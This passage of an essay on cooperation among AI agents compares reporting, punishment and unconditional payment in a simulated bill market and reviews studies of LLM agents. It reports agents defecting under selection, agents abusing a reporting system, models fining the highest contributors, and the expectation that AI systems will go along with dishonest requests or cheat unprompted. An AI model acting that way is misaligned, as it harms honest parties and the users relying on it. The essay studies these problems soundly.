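| **Also removes reporters whose reports fail** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| **Weighs reports by reliability** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| **Weighs by reliability, with escalating penalties** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

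Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and used less checking than the simplest check in eight of them. In the best case, they removed half as many good agents as the original system while removing the same share of bad agents. Removing reporters that failed a check worked better against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, scoring 6.83 in the chatbot environment, but it also removed good agents that had made a mistake.

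These results favour reporting over the other options, but the experiment had limits. The agents were either good or bad, nobody attacked the model that did the checking, and no group cooperated without ever reporting. Under the escalating version, a bad agent can be removed only if other agents report it, so a population full of cooperators that never report would presumably keep its bad agents for longer.

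An institution can also enforce a bad rule efficiently. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose separating the monitoring of behaviour, the assessment of why an agent disobeyed, and the response. Their system sanctions some disobedience but also logs it as a sign that the rule may need reform. It sanctions trolls too, but gives them no say in reform.

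### Punishing directly

In the bill market, if agents fine suppliers, only 35 checkers are needed to deter padding, down from 75, because a supplier who is caught loses the fine as well as the order. Each agent's owner pays 10 for every padded bill the agent catches, but the deterrent protects all 125 buyers, so an owner who compares costs will prefer that other people's agents do the fining.

Mistakes also cost more here than under the other options. A padded surcharge of 30 moves money from the buyer to the supplier, whereas a fine of 30 that costs 10 to impose destroys 40. If the supplier's agent fines back at the same cost, the two together lose 80. In the human experiments with second-stage punishment, people readily fined back. An agent that punishes directly therefore has to be very sure that a violation occurred and who committed it. The language models that often fined the highest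 contributors would not meet that standard.

Contracts avoid part of the problem, because the parties agree on the penalty before anyone defects. They still need someone to establish what happened.

### Which agents owners keep

An owner could also let the agent choose its own strategy and prompt it to care about the group. Such prompts may not last, however. When Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) let prompts evolve, the prompts collapsed into defection if selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial if it acted on groups, according to a summary by Huynh and colleagues.

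Group size matters too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selfish strategies took over groups of 64 in all three games tested. In groups of four, selection between groups preserved some cooperation in a public goods game and a shared-resource game, but not in a collective-risk game. This is probably because small groups differ more from one another. If half a population is selfish, about one in eight random groups of four is entirely selfish or entirely cooperative, whereas almost every group of 64 is mixed.

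A market in which agents have separate owners resembles selection on individuals, because each owner sees what its own agent earned and replaces it if another product earns more. A firm that runs a whole team of agents can judge them by the team's total earnings, which is closer to selection on groups, but it has no reason to count how its agents affect outsiders. Prosocial prompts should therefore last longer for dealings within an organisation than for dealings between organisations.

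Conditional strategies are less exposed to this pressure. In Tewolde's comparison, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated without a supporting arrangement. But when agents met repeatedly, selection raised cooperation to nearly 100%. Prompts can also help if they make an agent more responsive and not just nicer. The one-sentence reminder about total payoffs helped Qwen3-8B, for example.

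### The case for leaving agents unconditional

All four alternatives require an AI system to decide that somebody has done wrong, and it will sometimes be mistaken. Suppose suppliers claim 1,000 surcharges, of which 20 are false, and an agent misjudges 5% of the false claims and 5% of the honest ones. It refuses 19 false claims and 49 honest ones, so 72% of its refusals are wrong. That share rises as the agent deters more cheating. If only five of the 1,000 claims were false, 91% of its refusals would be wrong.

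Each wrongful refusal costs an honest supplier 50, counting the surcharge and a later order, so the 49 suppliers lose 2,450 in total. An agent that pays every claim loses 600 to the 20 false ones. If false claims stay this rare, unconditional payment is the kinder policy and possibly the cheaper one. In this market, though, they stay rare only because other buyers check.

If an agent checks a claim a second time before refusing, and the two checks' errors are independent, wrongful refusals fall from 49 to between two and three, and the agent still catches 18 of the false claims. Using another copy of the same model for the second check may not help at all, because it is likely to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes also mean that a supplier misjudged by one widely used agent could lose most of its customers at once, whereas a single suspicious human buyer could not do that much harm.

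A separate and serious objection to direct punishment is that people who don't accept a machine's right to fine them may treat the fine as an attack. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on the view that law enforcement is itself a social convention, because people decide whether to conform based on what they think others will do. The objection is much weaker against the other options, since any buyer may take its business elsewhere without official authority, and an agent that reports a violation leaves the verdict to a body whose authority people may already recognise.

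*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves that when contracts can't distinguish all the situations that may arise, some welfare is lost that no common mechanism can recover. The paper argues for prosocial agents, which give weight to other people's welfare. For example, a supplier who had to drive a long detour around a closed bridge might ask for a surcharge that the contract doesn't mention. A strict agent would refuse, but a prosocial one might pay. Concern for others is a reason to consider the supplier's case, but it can also be a reason to refuse, since a supplier who gets away with padding a bill will do it to the next buyer. The argument therefore supports judging each case more than it supports cooperating unconditionally.

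Much of what looks like unconditional cooperation is ordinary service. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a lease or tidy a spreadsheet isn't defecting against it, and an assistant that held grudges or demanded something in return would be worse at its job. The donation game doesn't describe this relationship, though it does apply when the agent deals with a third party for its user, or when the user and the agent's owner have opposing interests, as in Anthropic's shop.

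Han and colleagues warn that if rules ignore this difference and require AI systems to cooperate with each individual user, exploitation may become the norm and undermine the mutual benefits that people expect. They cite a review of more than 160 experiments with computer players, in which people behaved more selfishly towards the computers and could learn to exploit them once they knew what they were facing. Their warning is a forecast from laboratory games and models, and nobody has yet tested such a rule in a real market.

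Han and colleagues also describe experiments in which delegating a task to an AI made dishonesty more likely, and people preferred agents that would cheat without an explicit instruction. They expect AI systems to go along with dishonest requests because developers design them to please the user. In the bill market, a duty to cooperate with every user would also apply to the supplier's agent, so that agent could send the padded bill and another could pay it.
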